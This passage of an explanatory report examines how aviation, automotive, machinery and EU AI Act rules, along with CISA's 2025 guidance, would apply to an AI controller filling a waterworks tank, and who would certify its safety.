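| Machinery | EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Outside assessment of learned safety functions, proof that the machine stays within set limits |

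Aviation has the hardest adjustment to make because its software standards expect developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do this for the individual weights of a neural network. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists one of these standards, DO-178C, among those that exclude AI from the most critical functions. EASA's proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The draft from SAE and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, is for networks that finish learning before they are used in flight.

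If the tank's controller were an aircraft component, its developers would have to define its operating conditions, such as demand up to 0.05 m³/s, and show that the training data cover them. This evidence would support the safety case's claims about the network but not those about sensors and valves.

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, the main standard for vehicle electronics. A PAS is a preliminary specification that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO has since registered projects for a full ISO 8800 series, which will set general requirements for all AI methods and, in later parts, cover particular methods such as machine learning. The series concerns undesired behaviour of the whole vehicle caused by AI errors, so it starts from physical harm rather than the accuracy of a network. A similar standard for waterworks would start from under-treated water.

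Machinery law has the strictest rules on who checks the evidence. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), by the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that an independent assessment body must examine every safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning for a safety function. The manufacturer must also show that the machine stays within defined limits however its behaviour evolves. The term "self-evolving" leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers a network that stops learning before installation, but the firm reads it as covering any machine learning used for safety functions. Under either reading, AI that only saves electricity would not make a pump subject to this assessment.

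### The December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial plants

The guidance that CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and their partners published on 3 December 2025 applies directly to waterworks, but it is voluntary. It advises against using language models for safety decisions because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and because language models can produce plausible but false information.

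The advice does not define which setpoints count as safety decisions. An AI controller may choose the tank's inflow to save electricity, but the inflow also determines whether the water gets enough contact time. If a language model proposes the inflow, it makes the safety decision when its proposal goes straight to the valve, but when a conventional filter enforces the minimum level, the filter arguably makes that decision.

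For AI in general, the agencies recommend that operators:

- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control
- test the AI away from the running plant first, later with real hardware
- log the AI's decisions under an identity of its own
- add the AI's possible failures to the plant's safety procedures
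- require suppliers to disclose AI features and let the operator switch them off.

Fallback thresholds and tests fit easily into the tank's safety case. Human approval is harder to include, because the controller makes 1,440 decisions a day and a person approving each one would soon stop checking properly. An employee can sensibly approve the limits and the software version, and leave the individual commands to the decision module. If the fallback is manual control, the plant also has to keep training people to operate it manually.

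The guidance lists a lack of suitable standards as one obstacle. Existing international AI standards are mostly written for office and internet systems, and AI may be unable to meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

### The EU AI Act and water, gas and electricity supply

Unlike the guidance, the EU's AI Act is binding. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems and include risk management, control of data quality, documentation, logging and human oversight. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

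These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards that companies need for compliance were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Kind of AI | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply, and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
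| Safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duties will start on fixed dates, even if the standards are still missing. A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have to comply regardless. A private waterworks that installs an AI controller in 2026 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. If retraining the network counts as a significant change, however, it could end the exemption and lead to high compliance costs.

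It is also unclear whether the tank's controller would be a safety component. Under the 2026 amendment, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as efficiency, automation or better performance. But Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that AI whose failure could endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. A supplier may sell the tank's controller solely as a way to cut electricity bills, even though its failure could lead people to drink under-treated water.

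The European Commission published draft guidelines on such cases in May 2026, before the amendment. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes one of their examples, software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software counts as a safety component because a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. By the same reasoning, the tank's controller would count.

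However, a different part of the Act covers infrastructure, and there the draft gives more weight to the provider's stated purpose. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the route to high-risk status narrow, because the provider must intend the AI for use as a safety component. The Act's preamble supports this reading by describing safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. The Act could therefore impose its strictest duties on an AI system that monitors a water tank but not on one that controls how the tank is filled.

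Even if the controller is high-risk, no outside body has to examine it. For infrastructure, the Act lets the provider assess its own system.

The 2026 amendment also took machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly. The Commission now has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028. EUROGIP says this should spare manufacturers from assessing the same safety component under both laws.

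Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that it leaves a gap until then. Its example is a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, and that keeps no record to show why. The gap is narrower than the article suggests, because the Machinery Regulation will require outside assessment of learned safety functions from January 2027. But the regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data, the quality of which could determine whether the forklift recognises the person.

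### Who approves an AI controller at a waterworks

None of these rules requires an authority to approve a waterworks' AI controller before it starts operating. The company that runs the plant usually decides whether to use it and remains responsible for the water. In the United States, state drinking-water agencies review the plans for new treatment plants and major alterations, but replacing one control program with another may not count as a major alteration.

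Some existing rules for automation would cover an AI controller without mentioning AI. The *Recommended Standards for Water Works*, drawn up by ten US states and Ontario, include a policy on treatment plants that run unattended. It calls for an engineering report to the reviewing authority, automatic shutdown on major alarms and the ability to run everything manually. An authority that follows the policy would therefore review the plant's safeguards, but not necessarily the AI controller itself.

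Several kinds of certificate and official check can contribute evidence to the tank's safety case:

| Certificate or check | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SIL certificate for a float switch or valve | The device's design and failure rate | Whether staff installed it at the right height |
| Machinery assessment | Dangers from a particular machine | Whether the water gets enough contact time |
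| AI Act assessment, if the controller is high-risk | The AI system, its data, tests and documentation | Whether the plant's analysers and valves work |
| Certificate for a company's AI management (ISO/IEC 42001) | How the company organises its work on AI | Whether a particular controller is safe |
| Official water-quality monitoring | Samples and readings of the water itself | Whether tomorrow's water will be safe |

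Only the monitoring concerns the water itself, and it covers only water already delivered. More AI standards will not necessarily change this. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) cites more than 20 ISO/IEC documents, on topics such as risk management, bias, data quality and software life cycles. These documents cover how organisations build and assess AI or other software, so a waterworks could follow them all and still have a miscalibrated chlorine analyser.

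An independent assessor could come closer to certifying the outcome by accepting a safety case for the whole plant. British regulators already require a similar document, called a safety report, from the most hazardous chemical sites. Approval of a waterworks would cover only the plant, equipment and software versions in its safety case. A second waterworks with the same AI controller would need its own tracer test, valve timings and sensor checks, because the controller could be safe with one tank and unsafe with another.
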